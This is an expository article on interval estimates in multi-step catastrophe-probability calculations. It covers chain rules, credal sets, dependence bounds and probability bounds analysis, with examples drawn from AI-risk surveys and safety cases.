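# Interval estimates in multi-step calculations of catastrophe probability

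## Risk chains and what an interval on a step means

Analysts can't estimate the probability of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic from past cases alone, because there are too few of them, or none. Instead, they often list steps that must all happen for the catastrophe to occur, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. Such a list of steps, with its probabilities, is called a risk chain. The estimate for each step is usually a guess with some evidence behind it, so an analyst may prefer to give a range, such as 10% to 50%, and multiply the ranges. But a range can mean different things, and arithmetic that suits one meaning gives misleading results for another.

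### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The number on a step is a conditional probability: the probability of one event on the supposition that another has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) has the usual definition, in which the probability of B given A is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

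Multiply both sides by P(A) and the definition becomes a recipe for the probability that both events happen. Repeat the move for a third event and a fourth, and the result is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

The rule is exact and holds however the events are related. If A and B are independent, learning that A happened doesn't change the probability of B, so P(B | A) equals P(B). Otherwise the two can differ greatly, and only P(B | A) gives the correct product.

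Suppose a town's river tops its banks in 10 years out of 100 and its flood pumps fail in 8 years out of 100. Six of the 8 pump failures fall in high-water years, because the storms that swell the river also cut the power. The town then floods in 6 years out of 100. The chain rule gives the same answer, since the probability of high water (0.10) times the probability of pump failure given high water (0.6) is 0.06. Multiplying 0.10 by the overall pump failure rate of 0.08 would give 0.008, which is too low by a factor of 7.5.

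Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, probably made a mistake of this sort in 2015, when he put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. Silver counted six stages Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, for a product of 1 in 64. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, thinks the most likely error was ignoring the correlation between stages. A candidate who has already outlasted most of his rivals is more likely to survive the next stage. If the first stage stays at 50% and the five later ones rise to 80% each, the product is 16%. Trump's win doesn't by itself refute a 2% forecast, since 2% events do happen, but Silver later conceded that his figure had been far too low.

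Forecasts about AI show how much the condition can matter. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel of experts on the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median answer was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A risk chain whose first step is "AI progress is rapid" should therefore use the 10% figure. Using 2% would by itself make the result too low by a factor of five.

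### How far published estimates spread

Those were medians, and the answers behind a median can vary widely. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95% (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 2026). All of these people work in one field, which presumably attracts people who already think the risk is high.

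Estimates from a more mixed group vary more widely. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on short-range questions. The organisers reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the median specialist put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. A reader commenting under the 2026 survey calculated that the tournament's 5th and 95th percentiles for extinction caused by AI alone were roughly one in a million and 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

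*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to argue well, did little to close the gap between the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the two groups were about equally accurate on them overall. Accuracy on questions that resolve in three years may be a poor guide to accuracy on extinction by 2100.

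Some of the spread comes from the way people answer rather than from evidence about the risk. titotal quotes a result from the same research programme in which college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. At least one of those two numbers is badly wrong. A range on a step gives some hint that an estimate is this fragile, which a single figure does not.

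### One chain, three meanings

The following chain is invented, and its steps have no subject matter. It exists so that the arithmetic has something to work on.

| Step | Supposing that | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | [0.2, 0.6] |
| 2 | step 1 has happened | [0.1, 0.5] |
| 3 | steps 1 and 2 have happened | [0.3, 0.9] |
| 4 | steps 1, 2 and 3 have happened | [0.05, 0.5] |

Multiplying the four lower ends gives 0.0003, and multiplying the four upper ends gives 0.135. Whether those two numbers are useful depends on where the intervals came from.

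**Different people's answers.** Suppose an analyst polled several forecasters, and 0.1 and 0.5 are the lowest and highest answers for step 2. This range measures disagreement between forecasters, each of whom may be sure of their own answer. It also depends on who took part, since adding one person with an extreme view can stretch it. Multiplying the ends of the ranges can combine answers from different people. Say one forecaster gives step 1 a probability of 0.2 and step 2 a probability of 0.5, while another gives 0.6 and 0.1. Their own estimates for the two steps together are 0.10 and 0.06, which are close. Multiplying the lowest answers together and the highest answers together gives a range from 0.02 to 0.30, and neither forecaster's estimate is near either end. The sound procedure is to multiply each forecaster's own probabilities first and then look at the spread of the results.

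Averaging step by step has a similar flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of two people who both regard two events as independent. One assigns each event a probability of 1/3, and the other assigns each 2/3. Their probabilities for both events happening are therefore 1/9 and 4/9, which average 5/18, but averaging their estimates for each event first and then multiplying gives 1/4. The difference is small here, but if there were four such events, the two methods would give 0.105 and 0.0625.

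An interval on a step can be one analyst's 90% range. She then holds a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability. For step 2, she thinks there is a 5% chance that the right figure is below 0.1 and a 5% chance that it is above 0.5. This reading makes most sense when there is a right figure, such as the bias of a coin or the long-run failure rate of a machine. Multiplying the lower ends together and the upper ends together overstates her uncertainty about the whole chain. If her errors on the four steps are independent, the chance that all four right figures lie below their lower ends is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000, so the span from 0.0003 to 0.135 is much wider than a 90% range. She also still has a single probability for step 2 itself, which is the average of the possible values, weighted by how plausible she finds each.

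The spread of answers in a poll is easily confused with one person's range of uncertainty. A commenter on the 2026 survey argued that the answers understated the real uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive. The middle half of respondents had put the year by which human-level AI is as likely as not between 2031 and 2036, whereas the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence were 2027 and 2195. Another commenter pointed out that the first range is made of many people's medians, while the second describes one person's beliefs. People's medians can be close together even when each person is very uncertain. The two ranges also concern different milestones.

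An interval on a step can be read as the bounds of a **credal set**, the set of probability distributions that a person or group has not ruled out. On this reading, the analyst has excluded every value for step 2 below 0.1 or above 0.5, and she declines to say that any value in between is more plausible than another. Because she gives the values no weights, she cannot average them. Multiplying the four lower ends gives her lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, and multiplying the four upper ends gives her upper bound, provided that her set contains a distribution in which all four steps are at their lower ends and another in which all four are at their upper ends.

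### Lower and upper probability

Ordinary data can produce a credal set. *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026) gives the example of eight people who take a blood test that cannot tell group A from group B. The test shows that one person has AB, two have O, and five have either A or B. If the observed shares are used as probabilities, AB has probability 1/8 and O has 2/8. A can have any probability from 0 to 5/8, and B has the rest of that 5/8. The credal set contains every distribution that fits this description.

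The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For "A or O" in the blood example they are 2/8 and 7/8. The upper probability of an event is one minus the lower probability of the event not happening. So if a catastrophe has a lower probability of 0.0003, its absence has an upper probability of 0.9997.

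The two bounds omit some of the information in the set of distributions. A and B each have an upper probability of 5/8, but no distribution gives both of them 5/8 at once, and adding the two upper bounds gives 10/8, which is impossible for a probability. Likewise, the worst value for one step in a risk chain may be incompatible with the worst value for another.

One way to interpret the bounds is as betting rates. In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda explains that a person's lower probability for an event is the highest rate at which she would bet on it, and her upper probability is the lowest rate at which she would take the other side. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if all four steps of the invented chain happen. An analyst with bounds of 0.0003 and 0.135 would buy it for less than 0.0003 and sell it for more than 0.135. At prices in between, she is not committed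 to doing either. Miranda distinguishes two sources of such a gap. The person may have no settled opinion because she lacks information or has conflicting information, or she may have an opinion that she can't state to the second decimal place.

Credal sets and second-order distributions can imply different choices. Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 1961 holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse, so no single distribution fits both. A second-order distribution over the mix doesn't fit both either, because it averages out to one probability for blue. A credal set in which the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 can accommodate both choices if the person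 dislikes bets with unknown odds. How much this proves is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which the pattern was less common than its reputation suggests, and a rival explanation that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having rigged it.

One well-known decision rule, maxmin expected utility, requires bounds on the final probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 that a person whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions, including a dislike of unknown odds, acts as if she had a set of prior distributions and ranked each act by its lowest expected utility over that set. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe that causes a loss of 100 units. If the probability of catastrophe is between 0.0003 and 0.135, the expected loss without the safeguard is between 0.03 and 13.5. The rule uses only the 13.5, so she buys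 the safeguard, and a best guess in the middle of the range would not affect her choice. For a contract that pays out if the catastrophe happens, the rule uses the lower bound instead. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs this rule with a stricter standard, under which she prefers one act to another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set. Buying the safeguard is better than going without it only if the probability is above 0.01, which is inside the range, so the stricter standard does not rank the two.

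## How the range grows when uncertain steps are multiplied

Take a risk chain with n steps, and suppose the probability of each step i lies somewhere between aᵢ and bᵢ. Probabilities are never negative, so raising one of them while the others stay put can't lower the product. The product is therefore smallest when every step sits at its lower end and largest when every step sits at its upper end:

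a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ ≤ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ ≤ b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

An interval's endpoint ratio is its upper bound divided by its lower bound. Dividing the right-hand side of the formula by the left-hand side gives (b₁/a₁) × (b₂/a₂) × … × (bₙ/aₙ), so the endpoint ratios of the steps multiply and their logarithms add. The calculation for the invented four-step chain follows.

| Step | Ratio of this step | Range up to here | Ratio up to here | Absolute width up to here |
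|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | [0.2, 0.6] | 3 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 5 | [0.02, 0.30] | 15 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 3 | [0.006, 0.27] | 45 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 10 | [0.0003, 0.135] | 450 | 0.135 |

The ratio grows with every step while the absolute width shrinks. The final width of 0.135 is smaller than that of even the narrowest step, which is 0.4. Whether the analyst is more uncertain than when she started depends on what she wants to know.

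### Which width matters

The ratio of the upper bound to the lower matters when comparing this risk with another or deciding how much a safeguard is worth. A safeguard against a loss of 100 units, for instance, is worth between 0.03 and 13.5 units, and that 450-fold range is of little use for setting a budget. The absolute width determines how large a mistake is possible, so whatever figure the analyst picks from the range, her estimate of the expected loss will be off by at most about 13.5 units.

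The ratio also depends on whether she calculates the probability that the catastrophe happens or that it doesn't. The probability that it doesn't happen lies in [0.865, 0.9997], which has the same width of 0.135 but a ratio of only 1.16.

If she can study only one step, she can use the ratios to find the step where more research would cut the final ratio most. Narrowing step 4 from [0.05, 0.5] to [0.1, 0.2] gives a product of [0.0006, 0.054] and cuts the ratio from 450 to 90. Step 3 has the widest interval of the four in absolute terms, but even learning its exact value would only cut the ratio to 150.

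A smaller ratio doesn't necessarily settle a decision. At a cost of 1 unit, the safeguard is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.01, and the narrowed range still contains 0.01. Learning more about step 4 alone could not settle the decision; she would also have to learn something about another step. If step 4's probability were 0.05, the product would lie in [0.0003, 0.0135], and if it were 0.5, in [0.003, 0.135]. Both ranges contain 0.01, as does the range for every value in between.

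### Long chains and zero endpoints

Ranges widen quickly when a calculation has many steps and little evidence for them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, outline a path with six transitions, which starts with a hazardous process involving AI and passes through large-scale spread, failed intervention and failed recovery. They assign no probabilities and insist that each transition needs its own evidence. An analyst with almost no evidence might give each transition a range of [0.1, 0.9]. The product then runs from 0.000001 to about 0.53, so the upper bound is more than half a million times the lower.

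The upper end of that range is also somewhat questionable. A seemingly modest cap of 90% on each of the six steps rules out any probability above 53%, which excludes the view that this path is close to certain. That limit applies only to this path, but Sienicki and Sienicki stress that there are alternative routes, so the total risk could be higher.

A single lower bound of zero increases the endpoint ratio more than any number of wide intervals with positive lower bounds. If the analyst changes step 4 of the invented chain from [0.05, 0.5] to [0, 0.5], the lower bound of the product falls to zero and the endpoint ratio becomes infinite. No evidence about the other three steps can raise that bound. The upper bound stays at 0.135, and the absolute width hardly changes. So it's a bad idea to write 0 to mean "very small". A lower bound of 0.001 on step 4 would give the product a lower bound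 of 6 in a million, which the analyst can compare with other risks.

### Why the two bounds are exact

The bounds are exact if no distribution the analyst allows gives a value outside them and some allowed distribution reaches each end. The first condition follows from the chain rule and the inequality above, but proving the second requires constructing a distribution that reaches each end.

A run of the four-step chain can end in five ways: it stops at step 1, 2, 3 or 4, or it reaches the catastrophe. Pick any value for each step from its interval. The probability of stopping at step 3, for example, is then p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃). The five probabilities are never negative and always add up to 1, so they form a proper distribution, and its conditional probabilities are the chosen values. Picking all the lower ends, and then all the upper ends, gives these two distributions:

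| How the run ends | All steps at lower ends | All steps at upper ends |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at step 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Stops at step 2 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Stops at step 3 | 0.014 | 0.03 |
| Stops at step 4 | 0.0057 | 0.135 |
| Catastrophe | 0.0003 | 0.135 |

The argument relies on two conditions. Each interval has to bound the probability of a step *given that the earlier steps have happened*, and the analyst has to allow every combination of values from the intervals. The first condition fails if the intervals are for unconditional probabilities, and the second fails if the same unknown fact affects several steps. The events don't have to be independent, because the chain rule also holds for dependent events, as in the example of the town with the flood pumps.

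This is a special case of the marginal extension theorem, which the statistician Peter Walley published in 1991. The theorem covers any uncertain payoff, not just the probability of one event. It starts from bounds on a first variable and on a second variable given each value of the first. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, by de Cooman and Zaffalon, states that there is always a most cautious set of joint bounds that agrees with both, and that it can be found by working backwards. The paper also reports Walley's result that the lower bound equals the lowest value obtainable by freely combining the allowed distributions for the two variables. Any tighter bound would need information that the analyst hasn't supplied. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2009) gives the version for any finite number of steps.

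A ticket that pays 1 if the catastrophe happens can illustrate working backwards. Once three steps have happened, the ticket is worth at least 0.05. After two steps, it is worth at least 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015. After one step, it is worth at least 0.0015, and at the start, at least 0.0003.

*Imprecise probability trees* (2008) gives an example in which a forecaster flips up to n coins and stops at the first tails. She thinks each coin is roughly fair, with a probability of heads between ½ − δ and ½ + δ. Working backwards gives a lower probability of (½ − δ)ⁿ for n heads in a row, and the same reasoning gives an upper probability of (½ + δ)ⁿ. With ten coins and a δ of 0.05, the range runs from 0.00034 to 0.0025. The upper probability is more than seven times the lower, though the probability for each coin is uncertain by only five percentage points either way.

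Zeros also cause trouble here, but only when someone starts with bounds on the whole chain and wants to recover the bounds on step 2. If step 1 has probability zero, the probability of step 2 given step 1 is undefined, because the definition divides by zero. Multiplying forwards is unaffected, since the product is zero anyway. De Cooman and Zaffalon describe two rules for recovering the bounds. Natural extension, the more cautious rule, gives step 2 the uninformative range [0, 1] whenever the lower probability of step 1 is zero. Regular extension sets aside the distributions in which step 1 is impossible and conditions the rest on step 1, which in the invented chain returns the original [0.1, 0.5].

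### When every safeguard has to hold

Some arguments instead list conditions that must all hold for things to go well. Suppose safety needs six conditions, and each has a probability between 0.5 and 0.95 given that the earlier ones hold. The probability of safety is then between 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016 and 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74, so the probability of catastrophe is between 0.26 and 0.98.

Each of the six conditions fails with a probability between 0.05 and 0.5, so the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is 10. When one failure is enough for catastrophe, the ratio for the probability of catastrophe is only about 3.7. If catastrophe instead requires all six failures, the failure probabilities are multiplied, and the result ranges from 1 in 64 million to 1 in 64, a ratio of one million.

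The first ratio cannot exceed the largest ratio among the separate failure probabilities. Small failure probabilities roughly add, so if each is uncertain by a factor of 10, their total is uncertain by at most a factor of 10. When the failure probabilities are large, the upper bound levels off near 1, which makes the ratio smaller still.

So the choice of structure can matter more than any of the intervals, and the same subject can often be modelled with either structure. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of protection against destruction by AI. The technology may stall, humanity may ban it, powerful systems may have goals that spare humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Any one layer is enough for survival, so destruction requires all four to fail, and the failures form a risk chain. But the last layer requires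 people both to detect the dangerous systems and to disable them, so it fails if either step fails. A realistic calculation will usually mix the two structures.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. They took a small fragment of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The fragment has seven components, all of which must be right. To reach 95% confidence in its conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in every component, which they expect to be extremely difficult. The whole case is much larger, so the requirement would be stricter still.

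They got nearly the same requirement by multiplying the seven probabilities, assuming independence, and by adding up the seven components' chances of being wrong, at roughly 0.7% each. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the second doesn't need it, because the chance that at least one component is wrong is never more than the sum of the separate chances, however the components are related.

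Using intervals makes the fragment look less hopeless than the 99.3% figure does, but no more precise. Suppose each component has a probability between 0.98 and 0.999 of being right, given that the earlier ones are right. The chance that at least one is wrong is then between 0.7% and 13%. These bounds differ by a factor of 19, slightly less than the factor of 20 between the bounds on each component's chance of being wrong.

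### A quantity that appears twice

So far each probability has appeared once in the formula. Many calculations have branches, and then the same quantity can turn up in two places. Suppose a warning system fails with probability p. Catastrophe follows with probability a if it fails and b if it works, so the total probability is

pa + (1 − p)b

Let p be in [0.2, 0.6], a in [0.5, 0.7] and b in [0.1, 0.2]. Plain interval arithmetic handles the two terms separately. The first term, pa, lies in [0.10, 0.42] and the second, (1 − p)b, lies in [0.04, 0.16], so their sum lies in [0.14, 0.58]. But the sum can reach 0.14 only if p is 0.2 in the first term and 0.6 in the second, which is impossible because p is the same failure probability in both.

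The exact range is 0.32 wide, narrower than the 0.44 given by the plain method. Since a is always larger than b, a higher p always means a higher total. The minimum therefore has p, a and b all at their lower ends, which gives 0.18, and the maximum has them all at their upper ends, which gives 0.50.

People who work with interval arithmetic call this the dependency problem. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) states a theorem that Ramon Moore proved in 1966, which says that interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a continuous function if each variable occurs at most once in the expression. A simple product of steps meets this condition. Rewriting an expression that does not meet it can help, but not always. The formula above equals b + p(a − b), which contains p only once but b twice, and the result, [0.16,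 0.56], is still too wide.

A published formula for AI risk shows the problem in a form that rewriting does cure. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the key decisions (p₂), that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing (p₃), and that an initially well-aligned AI can't correct its goals later (p₄). Catastrophe can come about through p₃ or through p₄:

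p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

They illustrate it with made-up values chosen to match well-known people's overall estimates. Three of their scenarios give results between 15% and 20%. Across those three, p₁ ranges from 0.5 to 1, p₂ from 0.3 to 0.8, and p₃ and p₄ each from 0.1 to 0.5. Putting these ranges into the formula as it stands gives [0.02, 0.76].

Repeating p₁ and p₂ does not make the range too wide, because both terms rise when either quantity rises. Repeating p₃ does, because an increase in p₃ raises the first term and lowers the second. Rewriting the formula as p₁p₂[1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)], where each quantity appears once, gives a range of [0.03, 0.60], which is exact if the values can be combined freely. This is still much wider than the 15% to 20% that the three scenarios gave on their own, because free combination allows mixtures of values that none of the scenarios contains.

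If no rewriting works, an analyst can calculate the result for every combination of interval endpoints. The lowest and highest possible results will be among them, because formulas like these are linear in each probability when the others are held fixed. Four quantities give only 16 combinations, but thirty give more than a billion. Finding the exact range of a polynomial in several variables is NP-hard (*Real-number Computability from the Perspective of Computer Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (2017)), so no known method stays fast on every such problem as the number of variables grows.

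### Does splitting a step widen the result?

A more detailed chain often gives a wider range in practice, but multiplying the ratios does not make this mathematically necessary.

Suppose the analyst splits step 2, with its range of [0.1, 0.5], into two smaller steps. If she gives them [0.2, 0.8] and [0.25, 0.75], their product lies in [0.05, 0.6], and the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound rises from 5 to 12. If she has good data on the smaller steps and can give them [0.5, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.6], the product lies in [0.20, 0.42] and the ratio falls to 2.1. Splitting reduces the ratio only if the ratios of the smaller steps multiply to less than 5. If they are equal, each must be below about 2.2 for two steps, or about 1.5 for four, so the more steps she adds, the more precisely she has to estimate each one.

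In the first case she also had no reason to accept the wider range. If she still believes that the probability of step 2 as a whole lies in [0.1, 0.5], she can keep that bound alongside the new ones. Extra constraints can only remove distributions from a credal set, so the range for step 2 stays at [0.1, 0.5] or narrows. It widens only if she discards the old bound and rebuilds the estimate from the step's parts.

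Rebuilding a joint range from the bounds on its parts can lose information even when those bounds are correct. When the two forecasters' ranges were multiplied to give [0.02, 0.30], the ranges left out the fact that the forecaster with the higher figure for one step had the lower figure for the other. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) uses the term dynamic consistency for the case in which no information is lost, so the joint bounds equal those rebuilt from the parts by marginal extension. Otherwise, the rebuilt range is at least as wide as the original for every event, and wider for some.

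Barrett and colleagues noticed a related problem with single numbers. Adding any uncertain claim to a safety case lowers the computed confidence, so a more thorough case tends to score worse than a careless one. The lower score is right if the new claim is a requirement that everyone had overlooked, but splitting an old claim in two shouldn't change the score. A claim that deserves 90% should split into two parts of about 95% each, and an assessor who gives each part 90% out of habit ends up at 81%. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues applied, suggest raising the result by hand to credit the smaller and better-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues consider such adjustments ad hoc and subjective. Recording the original 90% and checking why the parts multiply to a lower figure would at least help explain the nine-point drop.

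## How dependence between steps changes the bounds

Multiplying the ends of the intervals gives exact bounds on the probability of a risk chain if each interval is conditional on the earlier steps and the analyst allows every combination of values. A different kind of dependence can violate each requirement.

Events can depend on each other, as high water and pump failure did in the flooded town. This dependence would remain even if the analyst knew every probability exactly.

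Estimates can also depend on each other. Suppose an engineer is unsure how likely a levee is to break and how likely its pumps are to fail, and the same contractor, of unknown quality, maintains both. Both probabilities are low if the contractor is good and high if the contractor is bad, so the engineer has no reason to pair the best figure for the levee with the worst figure for the pumps. These are linked estimates, meaning uncertain probabilities that can't vary independently because the same unknown fact affects both.

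An analyst who overlooks a link between her estimates gets a range that is at worst too wide, provided each interval is conditional on the earlier steps and contains the right value. The right answer still lies between the product of the lower ends and the product of the upper ends. Multiplying the overall rates of dependent events is a more serious mistake, because the right answer can then fall outside the range.

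### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

Let A and B be two events with probabilities a and b. They can't both happen more often than either one happens, so the probability of "A and B" is at most the smaller of a and b. The probability that at least one of them happens is a + b − P(A and B). That can't exceed 1, so P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1. Since a probability can't be negative either,

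max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

These are the Boole–Fréchet bounds. George Boole knew them in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that they are the narrowest bounds possible without information about how the events are related, according to *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004).

In the flood example, high water has a probability of 0.10 and pump failure 0.08, so the probability of both is between 0 and 0.08, and the actual figure was 0.06. It would be 0.08 if the pumps failed only in high-water years, and 0 if they never failed in those years.

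For n events, the upper bound on the probability that all of them occur is the smallest of the n probabilities, and the lower bound is their sum minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Neither bound falls when one of the probabilities rises, so an analyst with intervals can put the lower ends into the lower bound and the upper ends into the upper bound.

Suppose she discovers that the four intervals in the invented chain are for the probability of each step on its own, not its probability given the earlier steps. The upper bound for the whole chain becomes the smallest of 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.5. The lower bound is zero, because it can be positive only if the four probabilities add up to more than 3, and even their upper ends add up to only 2.5. The interval therefore widens from [0.0003, 0.135] to [0, 0.5]. If Nate Silver's six stages at 50% each are read the same way, the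 probability of all six can be anything from 0 to 50%.

The bounds are more useful when every event is likely. If four events each have a probability in [0.9, 0.95], the probability that all four happen is between 0.60 and 0.95, whereas multiplication gives [0.66, 0.81]. Assuming independence makes the most difference when events are rare. Ferson and colleagues consider two events with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002. Without an assumption about dependence, the probability of both is anywhere from 0 to 0.001. Assuming independence gives two in a million, which is 500 times below that upper bound. The two probabilities alone don't justify choosing the smaller number.

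An analyst may know the direction of the dependence but not its strength. For example, two parts from the same factory with the same repair history probably fail together more often than independent parts would. In that case the product ab becomes the lower bound, and the upper bound stays at min(a, b). If each step of the invented chain is at least as likely after the earlier ones have happened as it is overall, the range becomes [0.0003, 0.5]. If each is at most as likely, the range is [0, 0.135]. Only the second assumption lowers the upper bound, and it is hard to defend for steps that share a cause, such as a war or a storm.

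### Adams's rule for arguments with uncertain premises

The lower bound also appears in logic. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. They start from the rule, usually credited to Ernest Adams, that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

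The rule follows from the Boole–Fréchet lower bound. If all the premises are true, the conclusion is true, so the conclusion is at least as probable as all the premises together. The lower bound on the premises together can be rewritten as

P(all premises) ≥ 1 − [(1 − a₁) + (1 − a₂) + … + (1 − aₙ)]

and the terms in the square brackets are the uncertainties. Four premises at 90% have uncertainties of 10% each, so the conclusion is at least 60% probable. Barrett and colleagues relied on the same inequality for their safety case.

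Adams and Levine state that if every premise is essential to the argument, some pattern of dependence raises the conclusion's uncertainty to the limit, which is the sum of the premises' uncertainties or 1, whichever is smaller. With ten essential premises at 90% each, the conclusion's probability can therefore be as low as zero. The same thing happens in a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, where "this ticket will lose" is 99.9% probable for each ticket, but "every ticket will lose" is certainly false.

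Redundancy helps, as Adams and Levine illustrate with a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom say they are Democrats. The conclusion "exactly 629 are Democrats" relies on every answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the uncertainties add up to 10, so the rule gives no useful bound. The conclusion "at least 600 are Democrats" can fail only if 30 or more of the 629 answers are wrong. On average 6.29 of them are wrong, so the chance that 30 or more are wrong is at most 6.29/30, or 21%, for any pattern of dependence. If the errors were independent, the chance would be below one in a billion.

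Adams and Levine call a valid argument "deceptively deductive" if its conclusion has no guaranteed probability unless one assumes that the errors in its premises are independent. A long argument for catastrophe, or for safety, can easily be of this type. Its author may have good evidence for each premise separately, but the confidence in the conclusion comes from an unstated assumption of independence.

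Adams and Levine remark that when premises are conditional, a product of probabilities can replace the sum of uncertainties. A risk chain works this way. If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, all ten happen with a probability of 0.35. If 0.9 is instead the probability of each step taken separately, the probability that all ten happen could be as low as 0. The interval for the conclusion can still widen as premises are added, though. *Degradation in Probability Logic* describes a result by Gilio that this happens in several standard forms of argument.

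### Probability bounds analysis

Engineers have built these inequalities into a method called probability bounds analysis, which combines interval arithmetic with probability theory. For an uncertain quantity, such as the temperature at which a pump fails, the analyst gives a lower and an upper curve that enclose all the distributions she considers possible, instead of a single distribution. The method then calculates bounds on the result, with or without an assumption about dependence.

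Ferson and colleagues illustrate the part about single events with a pressure tank that a pump fills with air. The tank ruptures if it is defective, if a relay fails, or if the pressure switch fails together with at least one of three other components. The probabilities of failure per use are 5 in a million for the tank, 30 in a million for the relay, 100 in a million for the pressure switch, and 30, 30 and 100 in a million for the three other components.

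| Assumption about dependence | Ruptures per million uses |
|---|---|
| All failures independent | about 35 |
| None between the pressure switch and the three other components | 35 to 135 |
| None between any of the components | 30 to about 140 |

Almost all of the increase comes from one step, which requires the pressure switch and one of the other three components to fail together. If failures are independent, this happens about 0.016 times in a million uses, negligible next to the 35 from the tank and the relay. If the pressure switch fails only when one of the others does, perhaps because a fire damages both, the figure is 100 in a million. Assuming independence could therefore understate the probability of this route to rupture by a factor of about 6,000.

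Uncertainty about the component probabilities matters much less in this example. Ferson and colleagues replaced the single figures with intervals, some running from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original value. They combined these with a mix of dependence assumptions, including a weak correlation between the pressure switch and the other three components, and got 29 to 41 ruptures per million uses.

Ferson and colleagues conclude that analysts should assume nothing about dependence by default, and should justify any narrower range with evidence. The resulting range can be too wide to act on. For the invented chain it is [0, 0.5], and almost any precaution would be justified at 0.5 and worthless at 0. This width makes the range less useful for decisions, but it is not evidence that the events are independent. A wide range can still prompt an analyst to find out which relationship matters. For the tank,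 an engineer can ignore most of the possible correlations and ask what could disable the pressure switch and the other components at the same time.

### Independence has several meanings for credal sets

An analyst may judge that two events, A and B, are unrelated even though she can only give a range for the probability of each. When each probability is a single number, this means that learning A happened leaves the probability of B unchanged or, equivalently, that the probability of both happening equals the product of their separate probabilities.

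With credal sets, the two formulations are no longer equivalent. Part of the reason is that averaging two distributions in which the events are independent can produce one in which they aren't, as happened with the two people's estimates earlier. A credal set that includes all such averages therefore contains distributions in which the events are dependent. Cozman reviews about a dozen proposed definitions of independence in *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*.

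Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, compare the main concepts of independence using two urns of ten balls each. The first urn has 5 red balls, 2 white balls and 3 of unknown colour, so the probability of drawing red is in [0.5, 0.8]. The second has 3 red, 3 white and 4 unknown, which gives [0.3, 0.7]. One ball is drawn from each urn, and the problem is to find the probability that the two balls have the same colour.

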